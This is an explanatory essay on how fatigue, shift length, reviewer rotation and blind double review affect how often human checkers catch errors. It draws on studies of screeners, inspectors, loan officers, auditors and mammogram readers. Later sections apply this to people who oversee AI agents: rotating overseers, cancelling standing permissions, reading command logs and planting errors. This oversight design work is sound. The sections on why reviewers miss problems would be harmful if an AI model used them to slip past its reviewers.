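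In July 2024, the FAA and the controllers' union agreed that controllers would get 10 hours' rest between ordinary shifts and 12 hours before and after a midnight shift (FAA, 2024). The rules took effect in January 2025. In August 2025, the FAA notice *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended the 12-hour rest before a midnight shift for the whole of the 2026 schedule, but kept the 12 hours afterwards and the general 10-hour minimum. Under the 2026 schedule, a controller can therefore finish a day shift and start a midnight shift 10 hours later, and those 10 hours include the journey home and back.

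Such rules also need enforcing. The agency analysed its published schedules for 2024 and found more than 4,000 violations of the fatigue rules then in force. The National Academies could not tell whether poor scheduling software or a shortage of staff caused them, and noted that nobody has shown empirically how staffing levels affect fatigue and safety.

Time on watch and lack of sleep need different remedies. Someone who has slept only three hours is tired from the first minute. If they hand over after 45 minutes to a colleague on the same roster, the replacement is probably just as tired. An organisation setting up shift rotation should therefore look at rest between shifts before it decides how long each shift should be.

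### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

Airport baggage screening has one of the strictest limits on continuous work. European regulation requires screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of viewing X-ray images. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) offers some support for short sessions. It compares screeners' hit rates on projected threats over four months by how long they had been working and how many bags they screened per minute. Detection was worse in longer shifts with a high flow of bags, where it fell within the first ten minutes. This fall did not appear in quieter shifts.

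The finding casts doubt on the 20-minute rule. If performance on a busy line drops within ten minutes, a screener who stops after 20 has spent half the session below their best, and if it doesn't drop on a quiet line, stopping after 20 minutes gains nothing. The speed of the line may matter more than the length of the session.

Researchers have since tested longer sessions. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger gave screeners an hour-long simulated task and found no general decline in detection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reported a four-month field study at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time while a control group of 19 kept to 20 minutes. Hit rates stayed stable over the hour when the workload was low or average. When it was high, screeners sped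 up as the session went on, and their hit rate fell. The researchers recommended considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

Forty-one screeners at one airport are too few to settle the rule for everyone. But the field study and Meuter and Lacherez both found that performance fell when bags came quickly, even though they draw opposite conclusions about session length. That also fits Mackworth's experiment, where observers could not set their own pace.

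### Inspectors at the end of the day

Food-safety inspectors work at their own pace and move to a new place after each inspection, yet they too report less as the day goes on. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied about 12,000 inspections in three American states. Each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day reduced the violations they cited by about 3.7%. At that rate, an inspection after five hours of work would produce about 17% fewer citations than the same inspection at the start of the day. Citations fell by about another 5% when an inspection was likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time.

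Tiredness may explain the hourly decline, but the drop near the end of the day seems to come more from inspectors wanting to get home, which rest would not fix. A manager could instead schedule shorter inspections last, or stop booking ones that are bound to overrun.

Ibanez and Toffel also found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, which is hard to explain by fatigue. This pattern resembles the way reviewers adjust to how common errors seem to be. The data include only the violations that inspectors cited, so a drop in citations could come from missed violations or from greater leniency about violations they saw. The study is better evidence about the length and order of a working day than about whether to relieve people every half-hour.

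### A million women, and no decline

The best evidence against frequent rotation comes from breast screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the CO-OPS trial, which involved 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Readers work through mammograms in batches, with a median of 35 women per batch. Both readers used the same order in half the batches, chosen at random, and the second reader started from the opposite end in the others.

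If readers tire, using the same order is worse, because both readers are least alert for the same women. Reversing the order for one reader means that one is fresh for the women the other reads when tired. But the trial found practically no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the same order, and recalled 4.14% and 4.17%, respectively, for further tests.

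On its own, this comparison is a weaker test of fatigue than its size suggests. If each reader's miss rate rose steadily from 10% to 30% over a batch, and their misses were otherwise independent, both readers would miss about 4.3% of cancers with the same order and about 3.7% with the reversed order. Reversing the order would therefore lead to the detection of roughly 35 more cancers out of more than 5,000 in that half of the trial. The trial's 95% confidence interval ran from about 120 fewer cancers detected to about 240 more, so even a very steep decline in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

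*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) is a later analysis of the trial's data on 360 readers. It is more informative because it followed individual readers through their batches. The reversed order helped because the same women appeared early for one reader and late for the other. The share of cancers that readers found did not change significantly as they went through a batch. They became faster, and their overall accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms.

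That is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, and a higher threshold alone can't explain it, because that would have lowered detection too. These readers seem to have needed time to settle in, and a rule that moved them on every 15 minutes would have made them settle in again after each move.

Several differences could explain why the readers didn't follow Mackworth's pattern. They were experts, set their own pace, and had something to examine actively in each mammogram. The batches were also fairly short. At a minute per woman, 35 women would take just over half an hour, so the study provides little evidence about the third hour of reading. Tired readers may also have chosen to stop, which would remove some of the worst performance from the data.

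I think pace explains more of the disagreement between studies than expertise does. The airport screeners were also professionals, and their detection held up or fell depending on how quickly the bags came. No study has varied pace and expertise together, though, so this remains a judgement. If it is right, letting reviewers slow down or pause may do as much good as replacing them, and it needs no handover.

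### Working out a shift length

A simple model shows how to weigh the two costs. Suppose that a handover raises the miss rate by *B* for the first *h* minutes, and that fatigue raises it by a further *s* for every minute on watch. Over a shift of *T* minutes, the average addition to the miss rate is

*E* = *Bh*/*T* + *sT*/2.

The first term is the handover cost spread over the whole shift, so it shrinks as the shift gets longer. The second is the average effect of fatigue, which starts at zero and reaches *sT* by the end. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

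*T* = √(2*Bh*/*s*).

If a handover adds 10 percentage points to the miss rate for 10 minutes (*B* = 0.10, *h* = 10) and fatigue adds 0.1 percentage points per minute (*s* = 0.001), the best shift length is √2,000, or about 45 minutes. These inputs are invented, and the table shows how much the best length depends on the fatigue rate.

| Shift length | Added misses if *s* = 0.001 | Added misses if *s* = 0.0001 | Added misses if *s* = 0 |
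|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6.0 points | 5.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 45 minutes | 4.5 points | 2.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 60 minutes | 4.7 points | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 120 minutes | 6.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

At the higher fatigue rate, 45-minute and 60-minute shifts differ very little, so it isn't worth disrupting a team to hit the optimum exactly. At a tenth of that rate, the best shift is 141 minutes. If people don't tire at all, as the mammogram readers apparently didn't within a batch, every extra handover only adds misses.

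The loss from a handover varies just as much between jobs. Suitcases are unrelated to each other, so a screener can take over between bags with almost no loss. *B* is then close to zero, and short sessions don't harm detection. The main argument for extending the 20-minute limit is that frequent changes make staffing harder. *B* could be large for a controller, or for someone who takes over supervising an AI agent halfway through a long task, because both inherit a situation that is still developing.

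Improving the handover can reduce misses more than adjusting the schedule. If a better briefing cuts the catching-up time from ten minutes to five, a 45-minute shift adds 3.4 points to the miss rate instead of 4.5. Changing over at a natural break, such as the end of an agent's task, could reduce misses further because the outgoing overseer has less unfinished work to explain.

In the model, fatigue grows at a constant rate and the person taking over is fresh. Either assumption may be false. In Mackworth's data, most of the decline came early, and when that happens, changing overseers after two hours prevents very little of the loss. The model also leaves out the cost of having a second person available, which will often make the affordable shift longer than the most accurate one.

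A team could estimate *B* and *s* by comparing reviewers' catch rates on planted errors at different points in a shift, but this takes hundreds of planted errors. If the catch rate is normally 80%, detecting a 10-point drop just after handovers takes about 290 planted errors in the first ten minutes and as many later in the shift. Detecting the 6-point fall that *s* = 0.001 would produce after an hour takes about 770 at the start of the hour and 770 at the end. A team too small for that has to choose shift lengths based on the type of work. If items are unrelated and arrive at a forced pace, it can rotate people every 20 or 30 minutes at little risk. If reviewers set their own pace and need to know what happened earlier, shifts of an hour or more are a better starting point, with freedom to pause and handovers timed for quiet moments.

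## Rotating who reviews whom

Reviewers who return from a break still review the same people, so shift rotation doesn't reduce familiarity, which builds up over months or years. Assignment rotation is meant to break that familiarity. A reviewer who is familiar with the people and their work may stop looking in places that have always been clean, excuse a problem because they like the people responsible, or keep quiet about something because they approved it themselves last year. The best evidence is from a bank and concerns this last effect.

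### Loan officers who expected a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. Each firm had one loan officer, who recommended how much to lend and then rated the firm every month from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank required a 4 or 5 for firms already in default, so officers used their judgement only for ratings 1 to 3. An officer who downgraded a firm was in effect admitting that a loan they had recommended had gone badly.

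The bank recommended that no officer handle the same firm for more than three years. For the first two and a half years, the chance of a change of officer in any month was below 5%. Once an officer had handled a firm for 34 months, the chance of a change within the next three months was 58%.

The researchers tested how well the ratings predicted default over the following year, after allowing for other banks' ratings of the same firms. At the end of an officer's first year, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. At the end of the second year, there was no difference. At the end of the third year, when the officer was likely to be replaced, the gap was 28 points. Officers had become too optimistic and then corrected themselves, mostly by downgrading firms that did go on to default.

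A computer-generated rating based on accounts and repayment history showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves had not become easier to judge. More importantly, officers who kept their firms improved just as much as those who lost them. No one new had reviewed the firms they kept, so the officers must have improved because a successor might take over.

Their careers explain why. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor made the downgrade instead, the previous officer's loss was several times larger (the paper gives two to four times in one place and four to five in another). A successor who reported bad news in the first six months lost nothing by it. Incumbents therefore did better to downgrade a firm before a successor could, and downgrades were about ten times as common just before an expected rotation as just after it.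 The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings.

The study covers one bank whose officers all worked under the same rule, so it compares different times within a relationship, not banks with and without rotation. It also shows a weakness of fixed rotation dates, since the ratings had become nearly worthless by the middle of the three years. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that random rotation could provide the same incentive with fewer changes of officer.

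### When hiding a problem stops paying

The bank's results suggest a rough way to work out how often to rotate. Suppose a reviewer knows of a problem. Reporting it costs their reputation an amount *c*, and having a successor expose it costs *kc*. The successor finds it with probability *d*. In any month there is a chance *r* that the reviewer is replaced and a chance *v* that the problem disappears unnoticed. Replacement comes first with probability of roughly *r*/(*r* + *v*), so reporting is the cheaper choice if

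*kdr*/(*r* + *v*) > 1, or equivalently *r* > *v*/(*kd* − 1).

The table takes *k* = 4, in line with the bank, and an invented *v* of 5% a month.

| Successor's chance of finding the problem | Monthly chance of replacement needed | Longest average stint |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 44 months |
| 50% | 5% | 20 months |
| 30% | 25% | 4 months |
| 25% or less | no rate is high enough | none |

Even frequent rotation won't deter reviewers from hiding problems if their successors can't find them. Giving successors better records and more time may therefore achieve more than shortening each reviewer's term. The formula also assumes that replacement is equally likely every month. Under a fixed schedule, *r* is close to zero until the last few months, so a reviewer who finds a problem early can delay reporting it and hope it goes away.

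None of this applies to a problem the reviewer has never noticed. Knowing that a successor will take over may make them look again, but if they still miss the problem, someone else has to find it.

### Inspectors who return to the same site

Outside inspectors have less to hide than loan officers, because they didn't create what they inspect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers, all by one auditing company. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

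The study compared each factory with itself and adjusted for the fact that later audits tend to find fewer violations, whoever does them. The company said it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories. But the effect of a returning auditor is small. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, and two more training courses for a team's best-trained member were associated with enough extra recorded violations to offset the effect of a returning auditor.

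Violation counts also can't show whether a returning auditor missed anything, since the factory may have fixed exactly what that auditor looks for. George Ball, who researches plant inspections, makes a similar point in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* and prefers to count product recalls, which are harder to manipulate.

In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) matched 4,767 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of American medical device factories from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 later recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably at first, but became unreliable as the investigator got to know the plant.

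In their online appendix, Ball and colleagues report that investigators who knew a plant gave the most serious verdict about as often as those who didn't know it. A manager who tracked only how often each investigator gave that verdict would have missed the problem.

The 57% figure is based on only 171 third visits. Plants with the highest-risk products also tended to see the same investigator more often, which could explain some of the pattern. The researchers adjusted for product risk and recent recalls, and the result held when they looked only at routine inspections, but it is still a correlation.

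The order of visits seemed to matter too. In 73% of repeat visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and only these back-to-back visits were associated with more recalls. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, the risk was about 40% lower for each earlier visit. That difference is suspiciously large for one intervening inspector, but it suggests that knowing a plant is useful as long as another person checks it from time to time. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) estimates that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year and cost $800,000 in extra travel. That would be $8,000 per recall avoided, if familiarity really causes the recalls.

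### What a newcomer doesn't know

Financial auditing has some of the strictest rotation rules. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company and the partner who reviews it must each leave after five years and stay away for another five. European Union rules require lead partners to leave after seven years. Since 2016, they have also required listed companies to change their audit firm, normally after ten years, though member countries can allow longer.

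Some Chinese evidence favours rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors corrected draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year, so here too some of the improvement came before the successor arrived. Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, found that audits of 273 Chinese companies improved for three years after a change of partner. Audits improved most in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing auditors, and did not improve where the law was better developed.

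American results are less encouraging. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) used confidential regulatory data on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner, most of them compulsory. On average, audit quality neither declined over a partner's five-year term nor improved with a new partner, but companies did announce more corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) also found that more old errors came to light after a change, while new errors were as common as before.

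A newcomer may even do worse. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, found limited evidence that serious errors in the accounts become more likely after a compulsory change of audit partner, particularly if the audit firm hasn't had the client for long. This would make sense if the harm comes from lost knowledge, because a firm that is new to the client has few people who know it well enough to help the new partner.

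A new partner also needs time to learn about the client. Gipper and colleagues found that audit teams worked more hours in a new partner's first year, while the fee fell. Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2017), in *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation*, found higher fees and later reports. The studies differ on whether the audit firm or the client pays for the change. When a company switched audit firms, the increase in hours was larger, and the regulator was more likely to find fault with the first year's audit. Companies chose most of those switches, so the results are only a rough guide to Europe's compulsory ones.

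These results conflict less with the bank's than they seem to. Every American partner expected a successor within five years. If that kept them careful throughout, comparing years within a stint would show no difference even if the rule worked. Alternatively, rotation may add little because American auditors also face a reviewing partner, regulatory inspections and lawsuits. The contrast between Chinese provinces supports this second explanation. An organisation with few other checks should therefore expect more from rotation than one that already re-examines its reviewers' decisions.

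### Two weeks away from the desk

Banks also use a much shorter rotation called block leave. Since 1996 the US Federal Reserve has advised banks to make employees in sensitive jobs stay away for at least two consecutive weeks a year while somebody else does their work. Many frauds need constant attention. For example, a trader who hides a loss behind a fictitious trade has to replace that trade before it falls due and answer colleagues' questions about it. Two weeks is long enough for most pending transactions to settle and for the questions to reach someone else.

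Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, told police that he had taken only four days off in 2007 and that this should have alerted his managers. His case illustrates why an employer might require staff to take leave, but it doesn't show how much fraud mandatory leave prevents, and the large studies of rotation did not test it.

Leave won't expose misconduct if the work waits for the employee's return or if they log in from home, so the bank has to suspend their access and give the stand-in full responsibility. Leave can also reveal complacency in honest employees. A stand-in who asks why an alert goes off every morning may learn that the usual reviewer has dismissed it for a year without remembering why.

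### Interval, order, overlap and records

No single rotation interval suits every job. Familiarity seemed to do harm by the second visit at medical-device plants and by the second year at the bank, but not within five years in American audits. The time a newcomer needs to learn the job sets a lower limit on the interval. If learning takes three months, a reviewer who rotates every six months spends half of each rotation learning.

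With a fixed order, the next person can prepare, but the current one knows when they can relax. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat combined random assignment with other reforms. Random assignment keeps the threat of exposure steady but makes preparation difficult. An organisation can get much of both benefits by fixing the date of the permanent handover and having a stand-in take over in a few randomly chosen weeks.

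Two reviewers should not simply swap assignments, because each then has a reason to go easy on the other. Returning a reviewer to an old assignment also needs care. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examined Chinese audit partners, who could return to a client after two years, and found that those who did tended to treat their former clients more favourably. The medical-device results suggest the opposite, so a returning reviewer may be acceptable if someone else reviews in between and the reviewer has no personal ties to the site.

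A new reviewer who overlaps with their predecessor can save time. For large American clients, the next audit partner often shadows the outgoing one before taking over, and Gipper and colleagues found that the new partner then didn't need extra hours. But a successor who learns the job from the predecessor may also learn to ignore the same problems. CUHK Business School reports that close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors have raised doubts about rotation in China. As a precaution, the successor can review a sample of current work alone and write down their verdicts before the predecessor explains anything.

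Managers need written records to hold reviewers accountable after a rotation. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which managers can verify, from soft information, such as an officer's impression of a borrower. If a case based on soft information goes wrong after changing hands, managers can't tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one, so both can neglect the case. The outgoing reviewer should therefore record what evidence they checked, which exceptions they accepted and why, and which doubts remained. Each entry needs a date so that a later investigator can tell who knew what.

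### Reviewers tied to an agent, a project or a model

Nobody appears to have tested assignment rotation on people who oversee AI agents, so the case for using it there is inferred from banks, factories and audits. Its effect depends largely on what the reviewer is assigned to.

| Reviewer's tie | What familiarity may hide | Change that breaks the tie | What to write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Risky commands among its usual ones | An agent that does different work | Standing permissions, with reasons and expiry dates |
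| One project | Flaws in designs the reviewer approved earlier | A different project, even with the same agent | Past approvals that later work depends on |
| One model family | Faults that the reviewer now regards as normal | A model from another developer | Known faults, with examples and model versions |

Someone who approves one agent's routine commands can hand over after a few weeks, because there is little to learn. Rotation won't prevent habituation if the next agent is just as reliable, but it gives the organisation a chance to cancel the standing permissions. The new reviewer should start with none and grant again only those they can justify. A team can also do this without permanently changing reviewers, by suspending the permissions one reviewer has granted for two weeks while a colleague reads the prompts, much like block leave at a bank.

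A project reviewer most resembles the loan officer at the bank. If they approved the agent's database design in March and discover in June that it leaks customer records, reporting the flaw exposes their mistake. Stints of several months, with a short overlap and a handover at a milestone, seem a reasonable starting point. If the reviewer has no responsibility for earlier approvals, the gain from rotation is likely to be closer to the few per cent in the factory audits than to the large change at the bank.

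Few people know how a particular model family fails, so rotating its reviewers often would waste their knowledge. A major new version is a good time to replace some of them, because their experience with the old version may no longer apply, even though the trust it created persists. The organisation can keep one experienced reviewer and replace another, so that somebody still recognises the old faults.

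Overseers of agents have one advantage over loan officers. If the software logs every command and approval, a successor can see exactly what the predecessor allowed. This raises *d*, the chance of finding a hidden problem, but only if the successor has time to read part of the log. In the calculation above, raising *d* matters more than rotating overseers frequently.

### Signs that rotation isn't working

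A common warning sign is that flags jump after each change of reviewer, then slowly decline until the next one. Suppose the old reviewer raised 10 flags a month, of which 8 were real problems, and the new one raises 30. If 9 of the 30 are real, the extra flags are mostly due to the newcomer not understanding the system yet, and a better handover should help. If 24 are real, the old reviewer was missing or tolerating many real problems.

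Knowing when the problems began helps to separate the explanations. If most of the 24 began under the old reviewer, the newcomer is clearing a backlog. That is welcome once, but if it happens at every change, incumbents aren't worried about what a successor will find. When reviewers do worry about this, as they did at the bank, they report most of the bad news before the handover.

The decline that follows may be harmless, since a system improves as people fix its faults. But if the reviewer's catch rate on planted errors falls too, the stint is too long or the reviewer has stopped looking.

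The lack of any jump can also be a bad sign, because a successor who trained with the predecessor may have adopted the same exceptions. To check, a manager can give a sample of the predecessor's approved cases to someone who worked with neither of them. If that person finds serious problems that both reviewers passed, the rotation did not provide an independent review.

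## Blind double review: evidence from breast screening

Rotation still leaves each item with one reviewer at a time, and whatever that person overlooks goes through. In double review, two people judge the same item. Breast screening offers the best evidence on what the second one adds, because several European programmes have had two people read millions of mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and have later learned which women had cancer. The procedure has four steps:

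1. A first reader, usually a radiologist, examines a woman's mammograms and records whether to recall her for further tests.
2. A second reader examines the same images. In blind double review this reader can't see the first verdict. In non-blind reading they can.
3. If the readers agree, their verdict normally stands. If they disagree, the programme applies a combination rule. It may recall the woman because either reader asked for it, have the two readers discuss the case until they reach a consensus, or send it to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides.
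4. Hospital tests show which of the recalled women have cancer. Doctors also diagnose cancer in some of the other women before their next screening, and these interval cancers expose some of the readers' misses.

Screening researchers define programme sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers. This is a pessimistic estimate of the whole programme's catch rate, because some interval cancers were not yet visible when the readers looked.

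### How the combination rule changes the result

If either reader can trigger a recall, the pair catches every cancer that at least one of them flagged, but it also produces both readers' false alarms. If both must agree, there are fewer false alarms, but a cancer is missed whenever either reader misses it. Arbitration, in which a third judgement settles disagreements, falls between the two, and its results depend on how well that judgement separates cancers from false alarms.

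*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) followed 805,206 women at 33 English centres that used arbitration. The second reader alone detected 627 of the 7,055 cancers, or 8.9%. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists had read blind. Every woman whom either radiologist flagged was recalled. The second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616, along with 530 false alarms.

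| Programme and rule | Recalled per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, first reader alone | 47.6 | 8.0 | 39.6 |
| England, recall if either reader says so | 61.9 | 8.8 | 53.2 |
| England, arbitration (the actual rule) | 40.8 | 8.8 | 32.1 |
| Netherlands, first reader alone | 29.6 | 6.2 | 23.4 |
| Netherlands, recall if either says so (the actual rule) | 35.8 | 7.0 | 28.7 |

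With arbitration, the English programme found more cancers than the first reader would have found alone and raised about a fifth fewer false alarms. False alarms could fall because a first reader's flag did not lead to a recall by itself. Arbitrators decided not to recall about a third of the women whom at least one reader had flagged.

The table makes arbitration look slightly better than it is, because it counts only cancers that the programme found. If a reader flagged a cancer and the arbitrators dismissed it, it is missing from every English row. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how often this happens. Norwegian radiologists discussed every woman whom either reader had flagged, and dismissed 30,242 of them. Of these, 117 had an interval cancer and another 277 had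 a cancer found at the next screening. Some of those tumours will have been new, but the odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high as for women whom both readers had cleared.

Coolen and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in the single-reader rows. The first readers knew that somebody else would look at the same images, and they might have read them differently if they had been the only readers.

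Consensus rules can differ in strictness even though they share a name. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, compared two rules on the same 106,093 Dutch screens. Consensus resulted in 1,448 recalls and 528 detected cancers, and recalling every woman flagged by either radiologist would have resulted in 1,473 and 530. The results were so close because a woman was still recalled if just one radiologist wanted it after the discussion. In Norway, by contrast, three-quarters of the women about whom the readers had disagreed were not recalled after the discussion.

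Pooled studies leave it unclear whether double reading raises or lowers the number of false alarms. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, a meta-analysis, found that double reading with arbitration raised the odds of detecting a cancer by 2% to 15% and lowered the odds of recall by 4% to 8%. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimated that double reading with consensus or arbitration adds 37 detected cancers and 443 false alarms per 100,000 mammograms, but the confidence interval for false alarms ran from about 110 fewer to about 1,050 more. Arbitration can reduce false alarms, as it did in England, but not if the arbitrators rarely decide against recall.

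A programme need not arbitrate every disagreement. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues examined sending only low-suspicion disagreements to a third reader, which lowered the recall rate without lowering cancer detection. An organisation that copies this approach would act at once when either reviewer sees something alarming, and arbitrate only doubtful flags.

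### Hiding the first verdict

The Dutch and English programmes have both compared blind and non-blind reading, and their results seem to conflict. In the south of the Netherlands, Klompenhouwer's team alternated the two methods month by month over 87,487 screens. The catch rate was 83% in the blind months and 76% in the non-blind ones, and blind reading led to 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed data on 1,119,191 women from the English trial that had found no benefit in reversing the reading order. For about a third of the women, the software showed the second reader the word "Entered" instead of the first reader's verdict. Blind reading was associated with fewer recalls. The odds of recall were about 8% lower for a 60-year-old at her first screening (odds ratio 0.923) and about 13% lower for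 one who had attended before (0.871). Cancer detection did not clearly differ (odds ratio 1.029, 95% credible interval 0.970 to 1.089), and the catch rate was 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% without it.

The rules for combining the two readings explain much of this. The Dutch programme recalled a woman whenever her readers disagreed, while the English one sent disagreements to arbitration. A second reader who goes along with a visible first verdict therefore has different effects in the two countries.

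| Rule | First reader clears, second goes along instead of flagging | First reader flags, second goes along instead of clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if either says so | The woman loses her recall | Nothing changes |
| Arbitration | The woman loses a third look | The woman skips the third look and goes straight to tests |

Under the Dutch rule, deference can only reduce recalls, and some cancers are missed as a result. Under arbitration, deference can increase recalls, because a recall that both readers agree on gets no further review. English second readers did defer in this way. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had cleared her, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time in either case.

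Klompenhouwer's team also tried arbitration on their own data, which tests this explanation more directly. A third radiologist judged the disputed cases afterwards. Cooper and colleagues report that with this step the Dutch recall rate would have been 2.2% for blind reading and 2.3% for non-blind, so the difference in recalls reversed and matched the English one. The gap in catch rate narrowed from 7.6 percentage points to 3.3. Fewer than 800 Dutch women had cancer, too few to distinguish a 3.3-point gap from no gap, so the Dutch and English catch rates are no longer inconsistent.

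The rule can't explain why seeing the first verdict influenced Dutch readers so much more than English ones. In the Netherlands, disagreements accounted for 57% of recalls in the blind months and 29% in the others. In England, hiding the verdict raised the share of women readers disagreed about only from 3.37% to 3.57%. A Dutch reader who disagreed with a colleague's all-clear sent the woman to hospital, and nobody could overrule the decision, whereas an English reader asked for another opinion. That may have made Dutch readers more reluctant to dissent, but neither study measured this. English readers may also not have looked at the first verdict when it was available.

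The two studies also differ in design. In the Dutch comparison, one screening service alternated between the two methods each month. The English one mostly compared centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second with centres that didn't, and these may differ in other ways. First readers have no earlier verdict to see, yet they recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blind and 5.35% where the second wasn't, which suggests the centres did differ. That gap is larger than the difference in final recalls (3.96% against 4.16%), so blinding may not have caused the lower final recall rate. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction at six centres that used both methods.

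The evidence that readers defer is stronger than the evidence on recalls. If first readers at the blind centres recalled fewer women, their flags were probably more convincing, so second readers should have agreed with them more often, but they agreed less often.

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found signs of deference to seniority. In a Scottish service where second readers could choose to look at the first verdict, they agreed more with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less with colleagues who had less. Agreement was not related to the number of cancers a pair found. But the study had 11 readers and no data on interval cancers, so it could easily have overlooked some harm.

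Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer adds little work, since in England it led to only two more disputes per 1,000 women. If either reviewer can stop an item, blinding should mainly help maintain the share of problems caught. If a third person settles disputes, it should mainly keep weak flags from passing unchallenged.

### When the second checker puts in less effort

Screening records include checkers' verdicts but not how carefully they looked. A second checker who can see the first verdict may look less carefully, which would be a form of social loafing. Knowing only that there is another checker may do less harm than seeing their verdict, but we can't tell from the screening data. Even if the second checker is less careful, the pair will probably still catch more than one checker alone.

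A second checker who sometimes copies the first still helps. If each person misses 20% of errors, two people working independently both miss 4%. If the second person copies a visible all-clear a quarter of the time, the pair misses 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. That is twice the rate for independent checkers but still well below the 20% that one person misses alone. The second checker adds nothing only if they copy every time.

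The calculation leaves out any effect on the first checker, who may relax because a second check will follow. Hiding the first verdict from the second checker would not prevent this, and an organisation would have to measure it separately, for example by planting errors at the first stage.

### Misses that two readers share

The figure of 4% assumes that one reader's misses reveal nothing about the other's. To see what happens otherwise, let *X*₁ be 1 when the first reader misses an error and 0 when they catch it, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. Both miss the error when *X*₁*X*₂ = 1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a variable that is 1 with probability *m* is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The joint miss rate is therefore

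*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If both miss rates are 0.2, this simplifies to 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Errors that both miss | Share of the first reader's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

If two readers each catch 80% of errors and their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.4, the second reader catches fewer than half of the errors the first one missed. An organisation that multiplies the two miss rates would expect 4% of errors to get through, but 10.4% would.

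Two readers' misses can be correlated even if the readers never confer, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and that each reader misses 7.5% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Each reader then misses 6 easy errors and 14 hard ones, or 20% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, both readers miss about 0.5 of the easy errors (80 × 0.075²) and 9.8 of the hard ones (20 × 0.7²), or about 10.3% overall. The correlation across all 100 errors is 0.39, because most of the errors the first reader misses are hard ones, which the second reader is also likely to miss.

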